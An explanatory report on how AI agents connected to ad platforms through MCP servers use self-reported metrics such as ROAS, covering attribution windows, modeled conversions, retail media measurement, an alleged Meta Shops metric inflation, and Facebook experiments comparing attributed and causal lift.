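# AI agents and performance figures reported by interested platforms

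## What are platform-reported metrics, and how do AI agents use them?

Platform-reported metrics are performance figures that an advertising platform, such as Meta or Google, calculates and reports to buyers about the ads it sold them. They cover how many people saw an ad, how many clicked on it, and how much the advertiser earned in sales for each dollar it spent. Media buyers have long used these figures to decide where to spend next. In 2025 and 2026 the large platforms began to open their ad accounts to AI agents, which can use the figures in the same way. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as changing bids or budgets, over many steps with little human input.

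Suppose an online shop spends $500 a day on Meta ads and $500 a day on TikTok ads, and gives an agent access to both accounts. The agent asks each platform for last week's return. Meta reports $4 in sales per dollar spent and TikTok reports $3, so the agent moves $200 a day from TikTok to Meta. Meta receives the extra money because of a figure it supplied itself. The shop is the principal, meaning the person or firm the agent acts for, and it bears the loss if the figure was too high.

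Understanding the $4 figure requires a few advertising terms. A conversion is the outcome the advertiser wants, which here is a purchase but could also be a sign-up. Attribution is the rule that assigns credit for a conversion to one or more ads. A platform might claim credit for every purchase made within seven days of a click, for example. Return on ad spend, or ROAS, is the revenue credited to the ads divided by what the ads cost. The shop's ROAS on Meta is 4.

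A ROAS of 4 does not show that the ads caused the purchases. Someone who has already decided to buy a pair of boots may click on an ad for them on the way to the shop's website, and the platform will credit the sale to the ad. Incrementality refers to the outcomes that would not have happened without the ads. Suppose Meta credits its ads with $2,000 of the shop's daily sales, but customers would have spent $1,400 of that anyway. The ads then caused $600 of sales for $500 of spending, a return of 1.2, which is probably a loss once the shop has paid for the goods. If TikTok's ads caused most of the sales that TikTok counted, the agent moved the money in the wrong direction. Reported figures can also be too low, for example when a person sees an ad on a phone and later pays cash in a store that doesn't report its sales to the platform.

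Meta is an interested party in this case, which means it gains or loses depending on the figure it reports. A higher reported return tends to attract more spending. Calling a platform an interested party doesn't imply that it is dishonest, since it can apply its attribution rule honestly and still have chosen a rule that makes its results look better. TikTok is also an interested party, as is an agency that earns a percentage of its client's spending.

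### The platform's own automation and outside agents

Platforms have sold automated campaigns for some years, including Meta's Advantage+ and TikTok's Smart+. The advertiser provides a goal, a budget and some material, and the platform's software does much of the rest. At its May product summit, TikTok (2026) announced a Smart+ feature that picks which videos and images to run, and another that evaluates the campaign's performance and suggests changes. The company that sells the ads therefore also selects them, evaluates their performance and advises on the next purchase. Smart+ can decide how to spend a budget within TikTok, but it can't move the budget to Meta.

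An outside agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or the advertiser's own program, works for the advertiser, at least in principle, and can compare several platforms. It usually connects to the ad account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to tools and data. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Each platform runs or publishes an MCP server, a program that gives the model a list of tools, each with a defined job such as "run this report" or "create this campaign". Before MCP, developers had to write custom code for every platform.

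Google describes the steps in its developer documentation. A user asks how a campaign is performing this week. The model chooses a search tool from those available, and the server turns the request into a query to Google's advertising system. Structured results enter the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and the model uses them to write an answer. The protocol delivers the platform's figure to the model but doesn't make it more reliable.

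Platforms have their own reasons for hosting these connections. In Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*, the advertising technology specialist Shirley Marschall says that when traffic runs through someone else's server, a platform cannot see how agents query it or what they compare it against. A platform that hosts the server can see at least the queries, so the seller knows which figures the buyer's agent asks for before spending money.

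### What an agent can read and change

Google released its server in October 2025, and at first it could only read data. Amazon opened its own to a wider group of partners in February 2026 (Despins, 2026, *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*). Meta followed in April with a server that could create and edit campaigns from launch, and in July it let any developer build on that server (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*). TikTok announced its server in May. X came last, on August 24, with 23 tools, ten of which could write to live accounts (PPC Land, 2026, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*). X's documentation now lists 74 tools.

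Google's server is the one that still doesn't let agents change budgets. The trade journalist Rijo (2026) reported in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that a November 2 release gave the server its first four tools for changing accounts.

| Platform | An agent can read | An agent can change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Campaign results, budgets, status | Images, links and other ad assets, video uploads, labels; no access to campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords | Rijo |
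| Amazon | Performance reports, billing data | Campaigns, account settings | Despins |
| Meta | Spending, impressions, click rates, ROAS | Campaigns, ads, audiences, product catalogs, experiments | Levitan and Patel |
| TikTok | Performance and creative analysis | Campaigns, bids, budgets, targeting | Digiday |
| X | Campaign statistics, reach estimates, conversions | Campaigns, budgets, audiences, ads, tracking pixels | X |

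The limits on these powers vary, and some are weaker than they look. Google switched its four new tools on by default while its guide still described the server as read-only, so an agency that approved the server because of that description may now have one that can change accounts. Each change made with these tools requires a dry run and a confirmation. Google also offers a plugin for coding agents such as Claude Code that generates scripts for changing accounts. An agent with permission to run such scripts could alter a budget without the server.

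X creates every campaign paused and presents this as a safeguard. However, the tools for creating and activating campaigns are on the same list, so an agent with write permission can activate a campaign itself. To keep an agent read-only, an account owner can withhold write permission on X or set an equivalent rule on Meta.

Two items in the table concern the figures themselves. On X, an agent can create the tracking pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports purchases back to the platform, so the same agent may set up the conversion count and then use it to manage the budget. On Meta, an agent can create and read lift tests, which are experiments that compare people eligible for the ads with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not get them. An agent connected to Meta can therefore request an estimate of what the ads caused as well as the ROAS. But it has to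 distinguish between the two, and a lift test takes time and planning, while a ROAS query takes seconds.

After a substantial edit to a campaign's budget, bidding, audience or ads, Meta's delivery system goes through a learning phase, which typically lasts until the campaign has recorded 50 of the events it is optimized for. PPC Land notes that an agent without instructions about this phase could keep restarting it with frequent changes and make performance worse. A Meta employee who publicized the launch advised users to remind their agents about the learning phase.

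### What agents do with the figures

AI agents often make mistakes when reading ad accounts. *AD-Bench*, by Hu, Sun and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent (2026), tested agents running on ten different models on 225 requests that real users had made on a working ad platform. An easy request was for yesterday's total cost across all accounts. A hard one was to determine whether the click rates of video ads and image ads both passed a threshold for excellence, which required several queries and a judgment. Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer overall and since superseded, answered 76.9 percent of all requests and 61.4 percent of the hardest group correctly on the first try.

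Many of the errors were small and hard to spot. Agents chose the right tool but entered the wrong date range, account filter or attribution window. The attribution window is the period after a click or view during which the platform credits a conversion to the ad. An agent that reads one campaign with a seven-day window and another with a one-day window is comparing different quantities, though both are labeled ROAS.

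AD-Bench grades an agent's answers against the results a human expert gets by querying the same platform. This is a sensible standard for an analytics assistant. It measures how faithfully the agent retrieves and processes the platform's numbers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the ads had sold anything.

Other researchers have trained language models to allocate money rather than answer questions. *DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project of Peking University and Alibaba, which sells advertising, describes two models trained to divide a fixed budget among several time periods. The first proposes a split based on a handful of past splits and the extra return that a little more money would have earned in each period. The second adjusts that split round after round as new returns arrive. The aim is to make the return on the last dollar equal in every period, because if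 the last dollar earns more in one period than in another, moving money to the higher-earning period raises the total return.

The reasoning is sound when each additional dollar earns less than the one before it and the return figures are accurate. Song and colleagues judge an allocation by the same kind of return figure that the models receive as feedback. That is reasonable for a study of planning with little data, but a system designed this way has no separate means of detecting that a return figure credits ads with sales they did not cause.

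### Agents in commercial use

Agencies have started letting AI agents buy advertising. *AI agents now buy media* (Rijo, 2026), drawing on an article in Digiday, reports that Klaudia Smykowska, a group director at the agency Rise, has run AI buying agents for a supermarket client since June 2026. She checks whether the agents follow their instructions using an audit log that PubMatic built into its platform. PubMatic is an advertising technology company that earns its money by helping publishers sell ad space. In August it reported more than 80 autonomous campaigns on its platform, a small number compared with the whole advertising market.

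Most published results come from the companies involved. The agency Butler/Till ran a campaign for adults aged 21 and over in which agents on PubMatic's platform did all the planning and buying. According to MediaPost, the campaign beat the original plan on every major metric. Butler/Till and PubMatic released those results themselves, and both can use them to sell their services.

The return on a connected-television test in September was more striking. Connected television is programming streamed over the internet, where advertisers can target households. According to Rijo, a small wellness brand spent $25,000 on media and disclosed a return of five times that amount, or about $125,000. Adweek's *Wellness Brand Rouge Care Let AI Agents Buy Its TV Ads* (2026) identifies the brand and explains that one agent planned the campaign and another bought the ads.

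Rouge Care disclosed the return but may not have calculated it. The brand may have used its own sales records, or it may have repeated a number from the seller of the airtime or the supplier of the agents. Who calculated it matters especially for television, because viewers usually cannot click on an ad, so someone has to choose a rule for linking later purchases to it. Unless that person compared households that saw the ads with similar households that did not, the fivefold return is an attributed figure, like the shop's 4, and could be well above the return the ads caused. Either way, one test by one small brand would be weak evidence.

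### How much autonomy marketers allow

Surveys give a broader picture, though the firms that commission them tend to sell the products being studied. DoubleVerify, which checks where online ads appear, also sells bidding algorithms. Its 2026 survey, which the research firm Sapio conducted in February, covered 2,020 marketing decision-makers in 25 countries. Half used AI from outside suppliers to optimize their bids, up from 42 percent in 2025, according to *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026). Time spent on manual adjustments barely fell, from 10 hours 12 minutes a week to 9 hours 58 minutes. DoubleVerify did not define a decision-maker or state how many people answered the bidding questions. The fieldwork also predates the Meta, TikTok and X servers, so the 50 percent figure mostly reflects older bidding software and is weak evidence about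 agents with access to whole accounts.

StackAdapt, a Toronto company that sells an ad-buying platform with AI features, asked marketers more directly how much authority they would give AI. The research firm NewtonX interviewed 500 marketers for it in May and June 2026, and *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results. Ninety percent were comfortable with AI that recommends actions while humans decide, and 78 percent with AI that acts within rules that humans set. Only half accepted AI that operates autonomously, even though the question specified that its performance had been proven. The question did not specify who would supply the proof. If the platform's ROAS counts as proof, the condition is easier to meet than respondents may have assumed.

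Marketers behaved more cautiously than their stated comfort suggested. Only 6 percent almost always acted on the AI recommendations that appear inside ad platforms. When NewtonX asked why they ignored recommendations, 42 percent said the advice seemed generic or irrelevant, and 12 percent said it seemed timed to drive spending rather than performance. The answers add up to 100 percent, which suggests that each respondent could give only one reason. If so, the 12 percent includes only those whose main reason was suspicion of the platform, and others may share that suspicion.

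## How does an ad platform arrive at its reported return?

An ad platform calculates its reported return by matching its record of who received an ad to the advertiser's record of who bought something, then dividing the revenue from the matched purchases by the cost of the ads. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which purchases to count.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example sells boots, and Instagram shows the shop's ad to a customer named Ana on Monday. She taps the link on Tuesday, looks around the website and leaves. On Friday she comes back and buys a pair for $100.

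### From the ad to the dashboard

Meta starts with an exposure log, which records each time its system served the ad to an account and what the person did next. Serving an ad only means sending it to someone's screen, so the log can't show whether Ana looked at it on Monday, but it does include her tap on Tuesday.

Meta learns about Friday's purchase from the shop, which can report it with a tracking pixel or send the order from its server through a connection called the Conversions API. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, the report includes the time of the purchase and information about the customer, and can include details of the order. Unless the shop marks the order for attribution only, Meta may use it to decide who gets the next ads as well as to calculate the reported return.

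Meta then has to establish that the person who bought the boots is the person who tapped the ad. The shop sends contact details such as Ana's email address and phone number in hashed form, as Meta's *Customer Information Parameters* requires. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same string, so Meta can look for an identical one among its own users. The match may fail if Ana shops with a different email address from the one she uses on Instagram.

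Once Meta has matched the purchase, it checks whether it falls within the attribution window. Jon Loomer Digital's *How Meta Ads Attribution Works in 2026* (2026) and Google's *About conversion windows* give the default windows, which advertisers can change within limits.

| What the person did with the ad | Meta's default window | Google's default window |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 7 days | 30 days |
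| Engaged in another way, such as watching a video | 1 day | 3 days |
| Received it and did nothing | 1 day | 1 day |

Ana bought the boots three days after her click, so Meta counts the sale. If she had waited twelve days, Meta would not have counted it by default, though Google by default counts a purchase made twelve days after a click on a Google ad.

Ana clicked on one ad, but many customers click on several, and then the platform needs a rule for dividing the credit. In an example from Google's *About attribution models*, a woman looking for a restaurant in Florence searches four times, first for restaurants in Tuscany and finally for one restaurant by name. She clicks on an ad for that restaurant each time, then reserves a table. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the fourth ad. Data-driven attribution, Google's default for most conversions, splits the credit among the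 four ads according to patterns in the advertiser's past data. Last click is simpler, but here it gives all the credit to an ad she saw when she already knew where she wanted to eat.

Last, Meta adds the value of the order, which the shop reported as $100, to the revenue it credits to the ads. If Ana returns on Sunday and buys a $40 belt, Meta counts that too, because by default it includes every purchase within the window. An advertiser can choose to count only the first purchase.

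An outside agent receives the platform's campaign results as numbers in a data feed, such as Meta's *Insights API*. In a sample response from that API, an action appears as a single total unless the query specifies separate counts by attribution window. The agent must request those counts to find out how much of the total depends on views and how much on clicks.

### View-through and modeled conversions

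A view-through conversion is a purchase by someone who received an ad and didn't interact with it. Ads do cause some of these purchases. A person may notice an ad for boots, keep scrolling, and search for the shop that evening. But Jon Loomer, who trains Meta advertisers, calls view-through the most likely source of inflated results, especially in remarketing (advertising to people who already know the business). Jon Loomer Digital describes a customer on a shop's email list who gets an ad and may never look at it. Within a day she responds to one of the shop's emails and buys something, and Meta credits the ad.

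Google lets advertisers extend the view-through window to 30 days, and its *View-through conversion window* notes that a longer window usually increases the number of conversions counted. Platforms have also differed in where they report view-through conversions. Meta includes them in its default results, but Search Engine Land's *Google is shrinking AdWords’ view-through conversion window default* explains that Google kept them out of its main Conversions column when its ad product was still called AdWords.

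Ad platforms use modeled conversions to fill gaps in matching ad clicks to later purchases. Some browsers block the cookies that connect the two, and some users refuse consent for tracking. In most such cases, Google has records of both the click and the purchase but can't connect them, according to its *About modeled online conversions*. The purchase is therefore usually real, and Google estimates whether one of its ads preceded it.

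Google's *Your guide to conversion modeling* describes the method. Google sorts the conversions it can link to clicks into subgroups, such as morning purchases in France, and calculates a conversion rate for each. It then sorts the unlinked clicks and purchases into the same subgroups and uses those rates to connect them. If 2% of clicks in an observed subgroup led to a purchase, 1,000 unlinked clicks from similar people would yield about 20 modeled conversions.

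Google tests its models by hiding some conversions it has already linked to ads and comparing the models' estimates with them. This is a reasonable test of whether the models reproduce Google's attribution, but it can't show whether the ads caused the purchases, because Google credited the hidden conversions to ads under its usual rules. Even so, Google writes that it reports modeled conversions only when confident they occurred "as a result of ad interactions", which readers could easily take as a claim about cause.

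The platform reports modeled and observed conversions in the same column. Modeled conversions can take up to five days to settle, and their value can rise after the first report. An agent that compares yesterday's return on ad spend (ROAS) with last week's may therefore see a decline that disappears once yesterday's figures settle.

### Why two platforms can claim the same sale

Suppose that on Friday, before buying the boots, Ana searched for the shop on Google and clicked its search ad. Meta has a record of Tuesday's click and the purchase, and Google has a record of Friday's click and the same purchase. Each platform applies its rule to its own log and reports $100 in revenue, so the two dashboards together show $200 in sales when the shop made $100.

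Neither company has broken its rule. Google's "creditable channels" are those that may receive credit for a conversion. Under one setting, only Google's own ads are eligible, so Google could divide credit for Ana's purchase among several of its ads but would give none to Instagram. Other settings allow credit for other paid channels, or for unpaid ones such as ordinary search results.

The shop can detect this kind of double counting by adding up the sales the platforms claim and comparing the total with its own records. It still won't know which ad deserved the credit. The Instagram ad may have given Ana the idea and the Google ad only helped her find her way back to the shop, or she might have bought the boots without seeing either.

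### What the reported return leaves out

For example, a platform might credit a $10,000 campaign with 500 orders of $100 each. That is $50,000 in sales, so the platform reports a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 5. If 400 of those buyers would have ordered anyway, the ads caused only 100 orders, worth $10,000, and the incremental ROAS is 1. The reported return is five times the return the ads produced, even though all 500 orders are real and every buyer received an ad.

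The difference determines whether the campaign was worth running. If the goods in each order cost the shop $60, the shop keeps $40 per order. By the platform's count, 500 orders earn $20,000 before advertising costs and $10,000 after. But the 100 orders that the ads caused earn only $4,000 before advertising costs, so the campaign lost $6,000.

Three kinds of error can make a platform's reported return differ from the return its ads actually produced. Selection means that the ads went to people who were already likely to buy. Definition covers the choice of what to count and for how long. Misreporting, the only one that requires dishonesty, means that the platform supplied a figure it knew to be wrong, or hid how it had calculated one, knowing that this would mislead buyers.

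### Selection

Selection explains the 400 orders in the example. When an advertiser asks Meta for purchases, Meta's delivery system learns from past purchases and shows the ads to people likely to buy within the chosen window. The ads may well persuade some of them, but people who would have bought anyway count just as much toward the reported return. A system that got better at finding people who would have bought anyway could raise its ROAS without causing more sales.

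A more complex rule for dividing credit doesn't remove the problem. Google's *About data-driven attribution* describes a company that sells bike tours in New York. Customers who click on its "Bike tour New York" ad and later on its "Bike tour Brooklyn waterfront" ad buy tickets more often than those who click only on the Brooklyn ad, so the model moves some credit to the New York ad. The New York ad may have helped, but people who search for bike tours twice are probably more interested than those who search once, and more likely to buy a ticket anyway. Comparing buyers with non-buyers doesn't separate the effect of the ad from the interest that led to the click.

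Separating conversions the ads caused from those that would have happened anyway requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the ads, ideally a randomly chosen holdout. Since 2025 Meta has also offered "incremental attribution", which uses a model to predict whether an ad caused each conversion. Loomer reports little difference between his standard and incremental results, though he had already turned off view-through credit where he expected it to cause problems.

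### Definition

The clearest evidence on definitions comes from retail media networks, which are retailers' advertising businesses. A retailer can link ads to its own records of what shoppers bought, which should make its figures unusually reliable. *Retail Media ROAS Demystified* (2025), a white paper by the consulting firm Ovative with the ad business of the grocery chain Albertsons and two professors at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, tested how much the figures depend on the method. It recalculated the return on ad spend (ROAS) of 573 Albertsons display campaigns that ran outside the grocer's own websites from January 2023 to September 2024.

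The recalculation varied four choices, each of which some retailer could defend:

- Whose purchases count. Counting purchases by anyone in the household, instead of only the person who got the ad, raised ROAS by 25 percent on average.
- Which products count. Counting only the advertised brand, instead of all the parent company's associated brands, lowered it by 35 percent.
- What to do about sales that the retailer can't trace to a shopper, such as cash purchases without a loyalty card. Adding an estimate for them or leaving them out shifted ROAS by 37 percent.
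- Which ads count. Including ads that never appeared properly on a screen overstated ROAS by 5 percent.

Moving from the least to the most conservative method on all four lowered ROAS by 63 percent on average, and the middle half of campaigns fell by between 52 and 74 percent. The white paper works through three brands, changing one choice at a time:

| Method | Rice brand | Non-perishable food brand | Soft drink brand |
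|---|---|---|---|
| Least conservative on all four | $2.27 | $2.05 | $7.89 |
| Count the individual, not the household | $1.82 | $1.64 | $6.31 |
| Also count only the advertised brand | $1.60 | $0.61 | $0.93 |
| Also leave out untraceable sales | $1.09 | $0.45 | $0.55 |
| Also leave out ads that nobody could see | $1.04 | $0.43 | $0.53 |

The soft drink campaign looks excellent in the first row and like a waste of money in the last, though the ads, the shoppers and the purchases are the same. Most of the drop comes from excluding the parent company's other brands. The household step lowers all three figures by exactly a fifth, which suggests that Ovative applied an average instead of recalculating the figure for each brand.

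The estimate for untraceable sales can change the reported return almost as much. The simplest method divides the traced sales by the share of customers the retailer can match. With a match rate of 68 percent, $100,000 in traced sales becomes $147,059. For one brand with a match rate of 27 percent, the adjustment raised ROAS from $0.49 to $1.85. This method assumes that the shoppers a retailer can't trace buy like those it can, which is unlikely according to the white paper. Retailers don't usually include match rates in their standard reports, so a buyer or its agent has to request them.

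The range of 63 percent is probably too narrow, because Ovative didn't vary the attribution rule and left out the two strictest ways of choosing which products count. The lowest figure isn't the true one either, because all five rows count purchases that might have happened without the ads, and the lower rows omit untraceable purchases that the ads may have caused. Albertsons sells the ads and Ovative sells advice on measuring them, but the finding that retailers' ROAS figures aren't comparable is more credible because it does little to flatter Albertsons.

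Brett Gordon, one of the Kellogg professors, says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Your Ads Truly Paying Off?* (2025) that many of the retailers haven't thought much about whether the metrics they report are consistent. He doesn't think they are being sneaky. He warns that an advertiser who compares the same brand across several networks could misallocate its budget because the networks' methods differ. The shop's agent made this kind of comparison between Meta and TikTok. Comparing results over time within one network is safer, provided its method stays the same.

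Platforms change their attribution methods. Cutlip (2025) announced in *Ads Insights API Metric Availability Updates* that Meta would remove the 7-day and 28-day view windows from its data feed on January 12, 2026. In March, Meta narrowed its definition of a click. Until then, a like, share or save could count as a click, so a person who liked an ad on Monday and bought the product on Thursday could appear as a click-through conversion. PPC Land's *Meta rewrites click attribution rules finally aligning with Google Analytics* (2026) reports that only link clicks now qualify, and that Meta moved the other actions to a category called engage-through. Meta also reduced the viewing time required for a video view to count in that category from ten seconds to five. An agent comparing February's click-through conversions with April's could find a decline that came entirely from the new definition.

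Even incremental ROAS depends on definitions when it doesn't come from a randomized experiment. Ovative's *Retail Media iROAS Demystified* (2026) compared shoppers who got ads in 42 campaigns on Albertsons websites with similar shoppers who did not. Reasonable choices about how to pick the similar shoppers and calculate the extra revenue could give one campaign 54 different results. According to the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club, the choice of method could turn a positive result negative in 83 percent of the campaigns.

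### Alleged misreporting: Meta's Shops ads

Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleges that Meta inflated a metric for its Shops ads, which would be more serious than defining a metric badly. Shops ads sent people to product pages inside Facebook and Instagram. Purkayastha began working on them in March 2022, and Meta ended his employment in February 2025. His claims, which remain allegations, became public in August 2025 through an unfair dismissal case in London, according to AdNews' *Meta accused of inflating 'Shops Ads' metric* (2025).

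The complaint says that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes, which merchants don't keep, as revenue when it calculated ROAS for Shops ads. Meta excluded these amounts for its other ads, and Google and Amazon also excluded them, according to AdExchanger's summary in *Meta’s Latest Whistleblower Report; It’s QVC, But A Nightmare Dystopia*. Purkayastha says that Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that including them had inflated ROAS for Shops ads by 17 to 19 percent. At that rate, a ROAS of 4 would have been reported as about 4.7.

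According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, internal reports had shown 70 to 80 percent of Shops ads beating Meta's ordinary campaigns, against a benchmark of 60 percent. Purkayastha alleges that without the shipping and taxes, Shops ads did no better than ordinary ones and his team had missed its main target. He also alleges that Meta subsidized the bids of Shops ads by as much as 100 percent, so that a $10 bid could compete like a $20 bid.

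A subsidy would distort the comparison differently. If Meta paid part of the bid, the advertiser could get more ads and sales for its money, and its ROAS could be correct while the subsidy lasted. But the figure would be a poor guide to how Shops ads would perform without Meta's help, and an advertiser who didn't know about the subsidy couldn't adjust for it.

Including taxes and shipping in the reported return is an unusual definition, but a platform could disclose it. Andrew Hughes, founder of the consultancy Louder, told Mumbrella in *'A crack in the wall'* that the shopping software may have passed these amounts to Meta automatically, although he said the decision to include them was Meta's. It would be misreporting if, as alleged, Meta knew buyers were comparing figures calculated differently and did not tell them. Meta told Mumbrella that allegations about the integrity of its advertising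 practices "are without merit".

The tribunal hasn't ruled on any of these claims. Purkayastha asked for interim relief, which would have restored him to his job until a full hearing, but the judge refused in August 2025. The one-sentence judgment, the Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025), gives no reasons and does not mention the ad figures. Mumbrella reported that the case was going ahead. The British government's case page for *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), dated August 28, 2025, lists only that decision. Even a victory for Purkayastha might not establish that his claims are true, because the test under British whistleblowing law is whether an employee reasonably believed that wrongdoing had occurred, and his belief could have been reasonable but mistaken.

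### When the platform gets too little credit

Reported returns can also be too low. After Apple restricted tracking on iPhones in 2021, Facebook estimated that it was underreporting the results of ads on the affected devices by roughly 15 percent, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook soldiers on post-ATT with much-needed tweaks to its measurement suite*. Facebook had an interest in that estimate too, because it implied that the ads worked better than advertisers could see. But underreporting is plausible, because a platform can't credit an ad with a purchase it never learns about.

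In *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, Konitzer (2026) models an extreme case. A short-video platform runs an ad that makes people want a product, but many of them don't trust the platform's checkout and buy from a large online marketplace instead. The marketplace sends no data back, so the advertiser sees a poor return and cuts its spending on the platform. In the title's soccer metaphor, the platform sets up a goal for the marketplace, and this becomes an own goal when the platform loses the advertiser's spending.

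Let *d* be the share of buyers who go elsewhere, and *r* the share of those purchases that the platform nevertheless manages to match to its ad. Then:

reported ROAS = true ROAS × [1 − *d*(1 − *r*)]

If 75 percent buy elsewhere and no data comes back, the bracket equals 0.25, and the platform gets credit for a quarter of the sales it caused. The advertiser's budget for the platform can shrink even more. Konitzer's simulations assume that an advertiser must quadruple its spending to double its sales. Under that assumption, an advertiser who keeps spending until the reported return on the last dollar falls to a fixed minimum would give the platform one-sixteenth of the ideal budget. The marketplace may also credit the diverted sales to its own ads and attract the money the platform lost.

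In another simulation, the ads cause 15 extra purchases per 1,000 people, but 70 percent of buyers purchase elsewhere, and the platform counts only a tenth of those sales. The estimate from last-click attribution is 5.5 extra purchases per 1,000 people. The estimate from a randomized experiment that counts purchases wherever they occur is 15.4, with a margin of error of 1.0.

These results show that the error is possible and how its size depends on *d* and *r*, but not how common it is. Konitzer chose the 70 and 75 percent instead of measuring them. The simulations use the same assumptions as the formula, so their agreement with it confirms little beyond the arithmetic. Konitzer also works for GrowthLoop, which supplies the kind of experiment that performs well in the paper. The model also leaves out selection, because the ads cause every purchase in it.

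On a real platform, both errors can occur in the same campaign. In the earlier example, a $10,000 campaign was credited with 500 orders, of which the ads caused 100. If the ads also led to 300 orders on a marketplace that shared no data, they caused 400 orders worth $40,000, and the incremental ROAS is 4, not far below the reported 5. If they led to 600 marketplace orders instead, the incremental ROAS would be 7, and the reported figure would be too low.

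## How far do reported returns differ from experimental results?

Experiments have shown attributed results to be several times too high in some campaigns and too low in others. Only a few of these experiments check the kind of figure shown on a platform's dashboard. The best-known research, two studies of experiments at Facebook, instead tests whether statistical methods can work out an ad's effect from a platform's records without an experiment.

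### Why a randomized holdout can serve as the benchmark

A lift test randomly splits the people an advertiser wants to reach into a group that can get the ads and a holdout group that can't. If both groups are large, they will be nearly alike in age, income and shopping habits, and also in traits that nobody has recorded. The ads are then the only systematic difference between the groups, so the ads caused any extra purchases in the eligible group. In *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), Amazon's ad business describes such an experiment as the recognized solution.

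Zettelmeyer (2016), in *Digital Advertising Measurement*, describes a two-week campaign that a retailer ran on Facebook in 2015, aimed at 25.5 million users. Facebook made 70 percent of them eligible for the ads and held out the other 30 percent. When the retailer's ad won the auction for a space on a held-out user's screen, Facebook instead showed the runner-up, the ad that user would have seen without the campaign.

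Purchases were 0.012 percentage points more common in the eligible group. Only a quarter of that group had received an ad, and the whole difference must come from them, so the effect on them was about four times as large, or 0.045 points after rounding. Their purchase rate was 0.107 percent, and it would have been 0.062 percent without the ads.

Lift is the increase caused by the ads as a percentage of what would have happened without them. Here it is 0.045 divided by 0.062, or 73 percent. Of every 100,000 people who got the ad, 107 bought something, and 62 of those would have bought anyway. The true lift could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 113 percent.

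A retailer without a holdout might instead compare people who got the ad with eligible people who did not. In this campaign, that comparison gives a lift of 416 percent, which is far too high because the two groups were different to begin with. The delivery system shows the ad more to likely buyers, and people who open Facebook often enough to get the ad also tend to shop online more.

### What the Facebook studies tested

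Analysts have long tried to correct for such differences with statistics. A team from Northwestern University and Facebook, which included Zettelmeyer and Brett Gordon, tested how well this works against the results of 15 American experiments. The experiments covered 500 million user-experiment observations, according to *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019), a release from INFORMS, the study's publisher. A person who took part in two experiments counts as two observations.

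The team set the holdouts aside and tried to estimate each lift from the eligible group alone, as a firm without an experiment would have to. The simplest method compared people who got the ad with people of the same age and gender who did not. Propensity score matching estimated how likely each person was to get the ad, then compared people who got it with similarly likely people who did not. Other methods used regression to adjust for remaining differences. The team also repeated the estimates with progressively more data, from basic Facebook profiles to census figures and records of each user's activity.

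The results for purchases in five of the campaigns show how unpredictable the errors were:

| Campaign | Lift in the experiment | No adjustment | Matched on age and gender | Regression with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 118% | 117% | 52% |
| 4 (the retailer above) | 73% | 416% | 221% | 74% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 3,836% | 3,288% | 1,657% |
| 11 | 9% | 294% | 276% | 2% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 26% | 26% | −14% |

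For the retailer, the most detailed regression gave an estimate within a percentage point of the experimental result. The same method was wrong by a factor of almost 700 in campaign 9, and in campaign 15 it suggested that the ads had driven customers away. An analyst with only the regression could not have known which case applied.

Most of the errors were overestimates, and no method was reliable. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) reports that in half of the studies the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all methods. Zettelmeyer cautions that the 15 campaigns don't represent Facebook advertising as a whole. The team chose campaigns with more than a million users and no retargeting by the advertiser. They also scaled some numbers to protect confidentiality.

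In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used a larger sample of 663 Facebook experiments, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The experiments were selected at random from the large ones that American advertisers started between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million people, a tenth of them in the holdout.

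Most advertisers measured more than one outcome, which gave 1,673 results in all. Gordon and colleagues sorted them by their place in the purchase funnel, the steps from first interest to sale. Viewing a product page is an upper-funnel outcome, adding the product to a cart is mid-funnel, and buying it or completing a registration is lower-funnel.

They tested propensity score matching and a newer method called double machine learning. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who will get the ad and another to predict who will buy, and uses both to remove the part of the difference in purchases that the users' characteristics explain. These are the median lifts:

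| Part of the funnel | Experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better but still put the median lower-funnel lift at almost five times the experimental figure. Individual estimates were further off than the medians suggest. For lower-funnel outcomes, the typical gap between its estimates and the experimental results was 57 percentage points, while the median lift was only 5 percent. Some estimates were too low. Among lower-funnel outcomes with an experimental lift of around 4 percent, the median estimate was minus 7 percent.

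Both methods usually improved on a raw comparison of people who got the ad with people who didn't, but double machine learning increased the error in roughly a fifth of cases. The methods worked better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for remarketing, probably because people who already know a business often buy without an ad. Even for new customers, the average error was still large.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether a person gets an ad depends on who else is bidding at that moment and on predictions that Facebook keeps updating. Facebook doesn't store all of this for every auction, so no later analysis can fully reconstruct why one person got the ad and another didn't. Outside measurement firms generally have less data than Facebook, and Gordon and colleagues doubt that these firms could do better.

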